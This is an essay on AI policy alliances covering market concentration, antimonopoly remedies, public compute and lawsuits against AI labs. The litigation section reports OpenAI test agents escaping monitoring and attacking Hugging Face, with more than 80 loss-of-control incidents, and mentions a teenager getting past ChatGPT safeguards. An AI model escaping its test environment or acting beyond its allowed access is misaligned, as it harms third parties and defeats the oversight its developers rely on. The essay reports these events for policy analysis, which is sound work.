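Kapoor and colleagues chart opinion on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics take the potential seriously and ignore the obstacles. These critics see slowing the technology as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and want technology to fit them. When executives predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials, but want to know whether they could be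 made faster.

They favour many defences against AI risk, including alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and resilience, which they call the most neglected. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think a society that relies on keeping those models from people who would misuse them will be in trouble. They also plan to measure progress towards AI that automates AI research. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced.

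This is more promising common ground than a debate about whether AI is overhyped, because a union can worry about how an employer adopts AI while a safety researcher worries about what the next model can do. But the chart has no axis for who owns the technology, which is what AI Now and Open Markets care about most. Someone also has to pay for resilience. In their August letter, the companies largely asked for it at public expense, and unless they contribute, hospitals could end up paying the firms that created the danger for protection against it.

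### Which critics have moved

Public Citizen has moved furthest. In September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the group called for civil and criminal investigations in *Big Tech's Recklessness Warrants Civil and Criminal Investigation*. On 12 November, it and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a California court to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit*, 2026). The complaint describes unsafe products that "could kill us all" (quoted in Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). A few years ago, a consumer group would probably have left such language to the safety movement. The plaintiffs still don't trust AI executives, though they cite the executives' own warnings as evidence.

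The digital-rights group Fight for the Future, known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, has moved partway toward the AI safety movement's position. Its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that people can't trust "self-interested billionaires" but should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. Greer wants regulation that addresses both existing and future harms. Some unions have also moved closer to the movement. The AFL-CIO signed the 2023 letter against the summit's agenda, but in 2026 its technology institute endorsed the spirit of the Pro-Human declaration, with reservations.

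Other critics have not changed their position. On the same day as Greer's statement, Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Two weeks earlier, Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, rejected even the search for responsible uses as an "untenable middle ground". They still call the systems "synthetic text extruding machines". The Open Markets Institute's current programme still focuses mostly on corporate control, advertising and journalism.

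AI Now is harder to classify. In *AI Now Managing Director Sarah Myers West Gives Remarks*, West asked competition officials for scrutiny of AI systems before their public release and for stricter merger review. According to a summary on AI Now Institute's *Press* page, Khlaaf told WIRED in November 2026 that there were real safety concerns, which she distinguished from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". She pointed to the established field of risk assessment, which has its own standards and methods. AI Now could therefore support a law requiring labs to prove their systems are safe before release, but it would be unlikely to join a campaign that justified the law by the risk of human extinction.

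## Breaking up, regulating or publicly owning parts of the AI industry

AI Now and the Open Markets Institute complain that safety tests do not change who owns AI or how those owners do business. The anti-monopoly movement proposes changing both, and some of its supporters think this would make AI safer. Narechania and Sitaraman make the most detailed legal case for these changes in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

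Most AI laws address what a product does, such as giving biased answers. Narechania and Sitaraman think a government can sometimes do better by acting lower in the supply chain, at a point every user has to pass through. If cloud companies or model developers were liable for what their customers did, they would have to screen those customers. A government could also license everyone who rents computing power.

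They present this as a complement to direct regulation and focus mostly on the harms of bias, poor quality and loss of privacy. For catastrophic risk, the goal of having a checkpoint conflicts with the goal of more competition. Three cloud companies are easier to supervise than thirty, so a government that wants a checkpoint has some reason to leave the market concentrated.

### How concentrated each layer is

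Nvidia supplies about three-fifths of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Google is a serious challenger. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips made it the largest holder of AI computing power at the end of 2025, and Google now sells those chips to its competitors. In October 2026 OpenAI said it planned to buy some, and a securities filing showed that Anthropic had about $400 billion of commitments tied to them (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

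There are fewer suppliers further down the supply chain. Slawson writes in *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* that as of 2023 only the Taiwanese company TSMC could manufacture Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, and only the Dutch company ASML could make the machines that print such chips. An American law on ownership would be hard to apply to either company.

Amazon had 26 per cent of the world cloud computing market in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to industry figures in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Their combined 61 per cent was slightly below the 63 per cent that Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) gave for a year earlier. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time. Merger officials measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding up the results. The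 published shares give a total of about 1,350, well below the 1,800 at which American guidelines call a market highly concentrated.

But those figures include ordinary business computing. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

The model layer has several strong competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading labs were using in December 2025, measured in H100 chips:

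| Lab | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceX's AI business | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Customers are less evenly spread. *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Barnett, 2026) cites StatCounter figures that put ChatGPT's share of the American chatbot market at about 75 per cent in December 2025. That market scores above 5,700 on the concentration scale merger officials use. However, StatCounter measures the visits that chatbots send to other websites, which is only a rough guide to how much people use them.

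### The case that AI markets are competitive

In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House's National Economic Council, said that concentration in AI "does not seem to be a problem here right now" and called the existence of at least five frontier labs a blessing (Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). He was also pleased that every week one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark, which a safety advocate would see as part of a dangerous race between labs.

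The International Center for Law and Economics, a research centre sceptical of antitrust intervention, adds that Big Tech is itself a source of competition. OpenAI is the most visible leader in consumer AI, and it will face less competition if regulators keep Google and Microsoft out of the market. *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, the centre's post on Truth on the Market, objects to rules that try to prevent a monopoly before anyone has shown harm.

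Barnett examines the underlying theory that a company can use a monopoly in one market to take over the next. Chicago School scholars attacked that theory decades ago. If customers will pay $20 a month for a chatbot that costs $5 to provide, not counting computing, a company with a monopoly on computing can charge up to $15 for the computing, whichever lab makes the chatbot. Buying the lab wouldn't raise the $20, so the company must have some other reason to buy it, such as lower costs.

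Barnett accepts an exception. In the 1990s Microsoft gave away a web browser with Windows and restricted the channels its rival Netscape could use to distribute its own. Netscape's browser threatened to weaken Windows, so Microsoft had a reason to exclude it even if Microsoft earned nothing from browsers. Google might have a similar reason to hold back chatbots that replace its search engine, but so far it is selling chips to the companies that make such chatbots.

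He also warns that regulation could backfire. Frontier models cost so much that ordinary investors may not fund them, and independent labs have relied on large platforms for money and computing power. If regulators block those partnerships, model-building might move inside the platforms, which is roughly the opposite of what the anti-monopoly movement wants.

Barnett and Baasch have the more convincing argument about AI models, because several labs can build strong ones and it is hard to show that customers have suffered. Their argument is weaker for the hardware that models run on, where five companies' share of AI computing power rose by eight percentage points in under two years.

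### Structural separation

Railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal over coal from other mines along the line. The Hepburn Act of 1906 barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced or had an interest in. Such a rule is simple to enforce because an official only has to decide whether the railway owned the coal, not whether it treated a rival mine fairly.

The railways got around this rule by owning shares in coal companies. The Supreme Court held in 1909 that they could carry those companies' coal, because owning shares in a company is different from owning its coal. Big technology companies have large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a modern rule would need to cover shareholdings as well as outright ownership.

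The main separation Narechania and Sitaraman propose is between cloud computing and the layers above it. Cloud companies would sell computing power much as utilities sell electricity, with no models of their own to favour. Regulators could still let one company both make chips and run a cloud if they found that the two worked better together.

Suppose Congress barred companies that rent out cloud computing from owning frontier labs. Google would have to give up either its cloud business or DeepMind, and a separated DeepMind would have to rent computing power. Microsoft and Amazon would probably have to stop building frontier models themselves. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX currently has a lab and rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it would also have to choose. Meta isn't among the leading cloud sellers in the 2026 figures and could probably keep both its lab and its data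 centres.

A law that barred cloud providers from owning AI models should affect OpenAI and Anthropic the least, because they own very little of the hardware they use. But the market figures in Haranas now include both as cloud providers, Anthropic with 2 per cent of the market and OpenAI with about 1 per cent. If the law used that definition, Anthropic could not own the models it develops. Congress would have to distinguish between renting out processors and selling access to a model that runs on them.

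The main safety benefit of separating cloud companies from AI labs would be better supervision. A cloud company can see roughly how much computing power a customer uses, and could tell a regulator about a large training run that a lab had failed to report. Google has little reason to report its own lab, and would have somewhat more reason to report a separate company. Even then, reporting a customer who pays billions of dollars would be awkward, and the customer might move to a less strict provider unless the law bound every provider. Separation would also make the secret projects described in *AI-Enabled Coups* harder, because a plotter inside a lab would need to use another company's machines without raising suspicion.

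The effect on the race between labs is less encouraging. Google's search profits can fund DeepMind. If DeepMind were split from Google, it would need investors and paying customers, which would put it under pressure to release products early, though it would no longer face any pressure from Google to protect search. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent nearly all their computing power, and they don't seem to race any less than DeepMind.

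The number of frontier developers would stay about the same at first, but it might rise later if new labs could rent computing power on fair terms. Separation therefore looks worthwhile as a safety measure mainly if the law also requires cloud companies to report what they see.

### Public-utility rules

A milder approach lets a company own businesses in several layers but controls how it treats its customers. American railways in the nineteenth century gave secret discounts to favoured shippers, which helped Standard Oil crush smaller refiners. From 1887, federal law required railways to publish their prices and charge everyone the published rate. Without published prices, a company required to serve its rivals can still quote them a price they can't pay. In some industries, regulators set the prices themselves, allowing the owner a reasonable return.

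Few people want to join a small telephone network if they can't call people on the big one, so regulators required telephone companies to connect their networks, and later to let customers keep their numbers when they changed provider.

Narechania and Sitaraman apply these rules throughout the AI stack. Chip companies would have to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Cloud companies would have to accept all customers and publish uniform prices. Developers of major models might have to give every application developer access on the same terms. A common format for connecting software to models would let a business replace an OpenAI model with one from Google without rewriting its product. The European Union's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, already requires cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching.

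These rules are harder to enforce than separation. Officials have to audit prices and service, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to report a supplier they depend on.

Slawson explains that existing antitrust law is a poor substitute because companies may usually refuse to do business with a rival. The Supreme Court allowed an exception in a case from Aspen, Colorado, where the owner of three ski areas withdrew from a shared pass with the owner of the fourth and then refused to sell that competitor lift tickets even at full price. The Court upheld a verdict against the larger company, which seemed to be giving up profits to hurt its competitor. Later courts have read that case narrowly. In a suit against Facebook, the judge required that harming rivals be the only conceivable reason for the refusal.

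A cloud company that cut off a rival lab could therefore say that it needed the processors for its own model, even if the model barely improved. Slawson proposes "compute neutrality", which would make a company's computing division sell as if the company had no AI business to protect. Slawson's last resort is a nationalised supply of computing power.

Equal access creates a safety problem, because a cloud company that must serve everyone must serve people it has reason to distrust. Utility law has always allowed some exceptions, and Congress could let providers refuse customers who fail an identity check or want to do prohibited work. But a provider could use safety as an excuse to turn away competitors, so a regulator would need to write the grounds for refusal and hear appeals.

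Applying the rule to models would be riskier. A lab might train a model with exceptional hacking ability and first offer it only to a few security companies, so that they can repair weaknesses before criminals find them. A strict equal-access rule would forbid this because it favours some customers over others. Safety advocates would have good reason to oppose equal access to models unless the law allowed releases in stages.

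They have more to gain from rules that make switching between AI models easier. A hospital that can change models in a day can drop a lab after a serious accident, but one that would need a year to rebuild its software will probably keep using the lab's model. Easier switching also makes a regulator's threat to suspend a dangerous model more believable, because the suspension would disrupt fewer people.

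Neither set of rules requires labs to publish their models for anyone to download. Narechania and Sitaraman are sceptical of open-source AI as an answer to monopoly because it leaves the hardware and cloud layers concentrated. Large companies can also absorb open projects, as Amazon did when it built a competing service based on the database MongoDB. Safety advocates have their own objections to downloadable models, so it helps an alliance that a campaign for cloud regulation could leave the issue aside.

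### Public AI

A public option is a government service offered alongside private ones. It gives customers an alternative, which puts some pressure on private companies to treat them well. For example, Americans could keep their savings at the post office between 1911 and 1967, and many moved their money there when banks failed in the 1930s. Narechania and Sitaraman propose a public option for cloud computing, and also suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and government would own as a cooperative.

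SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, provides for a consortium of academics, union representatives, consumer advocates and technical experts to design a public cloud called CalCompute. The computing cluster would be publicly owned, preferably within the University of California, and would have staff to help people use it. Its stated purposes include developing AI that is safe and equitable. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but the design work depends on the legislature providing money. The law does not include a construction budget or specify how much computing power the cluster should have.

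The federal National AI Research Resource is further along. A government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, and in January 2024 a pilot began giving researchers access to computing power, much of it from companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman had warned that if the government mainly buys or borrows computing power from the dominant companies, it helps researchers but does little to create an alternative to those companies.

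Two Swiss federal universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released an AI model called Apertus in September 2025, along with its training data and code. They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer with more than 10,000 Nvidia processors, each roughly comparable to an H100.

All three are tiny compared with the frontier labs. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI had well over a hundred times as much computing power as Alps at the end of 2025. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to computing for 2026. At that rate, it would spend the full cost of the six-year federal proposal in less than three weeks.

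Programmes of this size can't take many customers from OpenAI or ease the race between AI companies, but they are unlikely to add a dangerous new competitor. Their main value for safety is expertise. A government that employs people who have trained large models is better able to judge what a lab tells it, and university researchers with enough computing power can study failures that companies would prefer not to disclose. CalCompute's designers could add to this benefit by reserving computing time for safety research.

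A public lab large enough to compete at the frontier wouldn't need to please investors, so it could hold back an unsafe model. But politicians would want results for their money, perhaps before an election or a rival country's announcement. If the lab published everything, as the Swiss did, it would spread dangerous capabilities once its models became strong enough. If it kept its models secret, it would give the head of government the kind of exclusive control that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

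Sanders's proposed public stake in the largest AI companies would work through existing labs instead of building new ones. But the public would receive half the profits along with its votes, and a government that came to rely on the money might be reluctant to slow the companies down.

### What Congress has proposed

Few of the competition bills in Congress were designed for AI. The best known, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, was the platform bill that groups lobbied for on Antitrust Day in 2022. It never reached a full Senate vote. Its definition of a platform included services that let people search or query large amounts of information, which might cover a popular chatbot, but the bill would not have stopped a cloud company from owning an AI lab.

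The CREATE AI Act would make the federal research resource permanent. Members of both parties introduced it in 2023 and again in 2025. It allows a mix of public and commercial computing, so it could pass without creating a real public option.

The Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act, from Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, would require the Pentagon to promote competition when it buys cloud computing and AI models, and to protect the government's control of its own data. The anti-monopoly and AI safety movements could work together most easily on this bill, because anti-monopoly advocates and researchers who study coups both have reason to want several independent suppliers.

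None of these bills would separate cloud companies from frontier labs or impose utility duties on the cloud market as a whole. Any bill still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

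## Treating AI as a defective product, after social media

AI Now's staff want labs to prove a system is safe before releasing it, which few laws yet require. Campaigners who have spent years fighting social media companies are already suing AI companies under older rules about dangerous products and dishonest sellers.

### From social media to chatbots

Tristan Harris worked on design ethics at Google before he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. The group argued that competition for people's attention, more than any particular post, made social media harmful. The 2020 film *The Social Dilemma* brought that idea to a large audience. In March 2023 Harris and his co-founder Aza Raskin gave a talk, *The AI Dilemma*, about the race among labs to release chatbots. They said that humanity's first contact with AI was with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media,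 and that humanity had lost.

Advocates of acting early argue that a technology gets harder to regulate as people come to depend on it. By the time lawmakers took social media's effects on teenagers seriously, billions of people used the platforms, and their owners could afford to fight any new rule. Instagram opened in 2010, but the landmark trials over its effects on young people's mental health ended only in March 2026. Lawyers moved faster on chatbots, filing the first wrongful-death suit less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

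The opposite mistake is to act before anyone knows what to fix. Even now, the evidence on social media is open to dispute. The California Attorney General cites research that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on it face double the risk of poor mental health, but poor mental health may also lead teenagers to spend more time online. A legislator in 2010 would have known much less and might have regulated the wrong feature.

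Tech Justice Law, a litigation group, supplied lawyers. Its *Ensuring AI Safety* sets out the premise that if it would be illegal or dangerous for a person to do something, a company shouldn't escape responsibility because software did it. The group has worked with the Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman, a former asbestos lawyer, founded in 2021 to sue social media companies. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 Tech Justice Law had filed about 16 suits against OpenAI, and that California's courts had combined many of them into one proceeding.

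Parents' groups brought evidence and public sympathy. In 2025 ParentsTogether Action tested the chatbot app Character.AI with the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group that had earlier campaigned against Apple. Adults using children's accounts recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours. The Heat Initiative has since joined Public Citizen in the November 2026 suit to halt frontier AI development (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

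### How the method works

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects technology companies from liability for what their users post. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains that the law kept most complaints about social media away from juries for decades. Lawyers eventually got around it by suing over features the companies had built themselves, such as endless feeds, autoplay and constant notifications.

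Product liability law gives plaintiffs two main ways to show that a design is defective. They can argue that the product is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, or that its dangers outweigh its benefits and the company could have used a safer design. For example, few parents would expect a chatbot to tell a 13-year-old that it loves him, and its developer could train it not to. Under strict liability, a family would need to prove that the design was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A company may also be liable for failing to warn customers about a danger.

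An attorney general can enforce state laws against unfair and deceptive practices by showing that a company's claims would probably mislead a reasonable customer. These laws are therefore useful when a company has promised safety but nobody can trace a particular injury to the broken promise.

Section 230 is less of an obstacle in chatbot cases because the company's own model writes the text. AI companies have instead argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech.

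### *Garcia* and *Raine*

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. He had killed himself after long, intimate conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. The families suing Character.AI also sued Google because it had paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and had rehired the founders, according to eWEEK's *Google and Character.AI Settle Teen Suicide Lawsuits*.

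Character.AI asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports that the judge refused. In the same May 2025 ruling, she allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not claims about the ideas it expressed.

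The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a social media feed. Instagram could turn off autoplay without changing any of its videos. In a chatbot, the affection that keeps a lonely teenager talking is part of the design, but it is also part of what the chatbot says.

No jury decided where the line falls, because Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this and several similar cases (Fortune 2026, citing court filings). They did not disclose terms or admit liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). The ruling that an app can be a product therefore remains one trial judge's view, which other courts may follow or ignore.

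The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They say ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking over several months, and that OpenAI rushed the release of the model he used. OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. Both sides can cite the same conversations, so the case depends heavily on whether a safer design would have ended them.

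*Raine* also influenced state officials. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already reviewing OpenAI's corporate restructuring when he and his Delaware counterpart wrote to its board about children's safety. Bonta said that perfection was impossible but that Adam's death was "avoidable" (Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025)). Florida's lawyers later used Adam's death to illustrate the danger to minors, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*.

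### The social media trials

In March 2026, two juries decided cases that used this method against social media companies. A New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta, which the state had accused of breaking its consumer-protection laws and concealing child sexual exploitation, Good Morning America reported. A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube in ways that encouraged addiction and harmed the mental health of a young woman known as Kaley G.M. The jury awarded her $6 million. Half was compensation, of which Meta owed 70 per cent and Google 30 per cent, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Snapchat and TikTok had settled with her before the trial.

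Six million dollars is trivial to Meta, but the Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a trial that helps both sides estimate what many similar claims are worth. Five months later, Meta settled with 29 states for $18 billion, and the verdicts probably strengthened the states' position.

The legal theory isn't secure yet. The Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A higher court might decide that an endless feed is only a way of showing people other users' posts, in which case Section 230 would apply. Chatbot cases could survive that ruling because they depend less on avoiding Section 230.

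### Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, which combine nearly every part of the method:

| Counts | Legal claim | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices | OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and reliable despite known dangers, and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent |
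| 5–6 | Negligence and gross negligence | OpenAI tested ChatGPT inadequately, and Altman pushed out a new model without enough safety review |
| 7–8 | Strict liability for defective design and failure to warn | ChatGPT gave users suggestions about self-harm and violence, which ordinary customers would not expect |
| 9 | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe by default |
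| 10 | Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health across the state |

Altman is a defendant in every count except the ninth. Florida wants to hold him personally liable, partly because he allegedly chose ChatGPT's features. The state seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and court orders barring the defendants from misleading the public and from collecting young children's data without consent. It had also opened a criminal investigation in May, after prosecutors read the ChatGPT conversations of the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

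In the design-defect count, Florida's lawyers argue that OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT despite knowing its dangers, which by the leaders' own account include human extinction, and that these dangers outweigh its benefits. The next paragraph returns to suicides and violence. The extinction argument is legally weak because the executives' warnings were mostly about future systems, and Florida can't recover damages for an extinction that hasn't happened. Still, a Republican attorney general had put the AI safety movement's central fear into a consumer-protection case.

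Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix find that many of the allegations repeat those against Meta, including manipulating users to keep them engaged and collecting children's data without proper consent. But by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the states' complaints also covered rogue agents. Iowa included a separate count about how OpenAI tests its agents.

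### California and the Hugging Face attack

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, doesn't depend on an injury to a child. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, but removed their usual safeguards for experiments, ran them in a flawed test environment, and then missed signs that the agents had escaped.

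Bonta argues that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people with promises of secure tests and constant monitoring. He also calls its conduct a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities, such as polluting a river, that endanger rights a whole community shares. A judge can order a company to remove such a danger before it causes the worst harm.

The nuisance claim is therefore the part of the method best suited to catastrophic risk. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, but the danger Bonta describes covers almost anything connected to the internet. He also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who fear a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

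American courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order making paint companies pay to remove lead paint from old homes. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law didn't cover selling a lawful product. California's claim against OpenAI may have a stronger legal basis than either of those cases, because it concerns a dangerous activity at the company's own premises.

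The financial penalties may be small, and a court order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, as well as restitution and any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 of these incidents as one violation each, the penalties would come to $400,000, but the total could be much larger if it counted misleading statements or the people who relied on them.

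OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California had singled out the company for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. His first point does little to defend OpenAI, but it is a good reason to want rules that cover every lab.

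### How far the method stretches

Product liability fits released products best, because a lab that keeps its most dangerous system for its own use hasn't sold anyone a defective product. Florida claims that ChatGPT was defective when it left OpenAI's control, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. Officials sometimes blur this difference. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" the model.

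Deception claims have a different weakness, because they depend on what a company has told people. A lab that promises little about safety gives a state less to sue over, which could encourage labs to say less. Laws such as California's SB 53 help by requiring large developers to publish their safety plans, which puts their commitments on record.

Cause is often the hardest thing to prove. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the Florida State University shooting. The company replied that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It could offer a similar defense if a terrorist used its model to make a weapon, but labs have published so many warnings about AI-aided bioweapons that they would struggle to call such an attack unforeseeable.

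Even if plaintiffs were certain to win in court, that might not deter a company enough. A lab can't pay more than it owns, so once an accident is large enough to bankrupt it, the threat of higher damages gives it no more reason to be careful. To address this, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The Hugging Face attack is an obvious candidate, since the known damage was modest and the agents were capable of far more.

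Investigations can also reveal things that labs would rather keep private. OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 incidents when it had publicly disclosed only 27. The difference matters for judging how well labs control their systems. But Bonta says the company refused to give details of all of them, even after a subpoena. His office also announced its investigation only in September, two months after the attack.

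## Conservative hostility to Big Tech and support for AI safety laws

Florida and Iowa, which both have Republican attorneys general, have each sued OpenAI. The Republican president calls the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and Republican leaders in Congress have not scheduled a vote on any of the main AI safety bills. On AI, the two attorneys general have more in common with conservative populists, who distrust large corporations and especially technology companies, than with their party's leaders.

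### The conservative populist case

Brad Littlejohn gives one of the clearest versions of this argument in *Fighting for a Better Future*. He works at American Compass, a think tank that wants conservatives to care more about workers and less about free markets. He starts with the family, arguing that AI companies exploit human weaknesses for easy profit and that children who grow up with their products miss the chance to form real relationships and become competent. He also says companies ask employees and artists to train their own replacements, and he asks whether Americans will remain "self-governing citizens" or give way to forces that democracy can't control.

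Littlejohn wants to regulate technology, not stop it. He compares regulation to the US Army Corps of Engineers, which can't stop a river but can keep it from flooding a town. He would leave much of the regulation to the states, citing subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching that decisions belong with the smallest body able to make them. Some of his allies are religious groups. To someone who believes that human beings have a special dignity, a chatbot that imitates affection for profit is wrong even if it harms nobody.

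An older grievance concerns speech. Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts after his supporters stormed the Capitol in January 2021, and many conservatives think the platforms also suppressed their views on Covid. Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the riot, now leads the group Humans First. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the same billionaires who "deplatformed President Trump" now want to develop dangerous AI without restraint.

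People who share these complaints want different things. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wants companies to pay for the damage they cause. At a hearing in September 2026, he said that AI agents are products, and that if one crashes a hospital's emergency room, its makers should be responsible. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a bill he was planning that would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would apply criminal hacking laws to both.

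Steve Bannon talks more about class. He has said that AI could "crush the working class" and that Trump's support for the industry is "crony capitalism", according to AlterNet's *Trump’s former chief strategist now warns*. In September 2026 he followed Bernie Sanders on stage at a Future of Life Institute conference and praised the senator's account of how AI might escape human control. But Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Sanders wanted Congress to act, while Bannon thought legislation would take too long and preferred an executive order from Trump.

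A third strand grew out of campaigns to protect children online, and includes the Institute for Family Studies, a research group on marriage and child-rearing. American Compass is closest to the anti-monopoly movement because it objects to Big Tech companies' market power as well as their treatment of children.

Some conservative populists now want strict rules on catastrophic risk. In May 2026 more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, signed a letter from Humans First, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They warned that powerful AI could help people design bioweapons or break into critical infrastructure, and wanted the government to test such systems and approve them before release. Their proposal goes well beyond California's SB 53, which doesn't require companies to get approval first.

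A signature does not always mean full agreement with the AI safety movement. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Sanders "fighting for the same thing", but the newspaper added that these new allies did not necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

### Alliance for a Better Future

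In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. Littlejohn and other conservatives organised against the attempt in a group chat, as part of a broader campaign, and on 1 July the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. The group then adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection", meaning that its members would accept a federal law overriding state laws only if it contained strong protections of its own.

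The group chat grew into Alliance for a Better Future, which launched on 23 March 2026. In its announcement, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards* (2026), the group promised to spend at least $10 million that year. The money would fund lobbying in Washington and the states, as well as advertising, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026).

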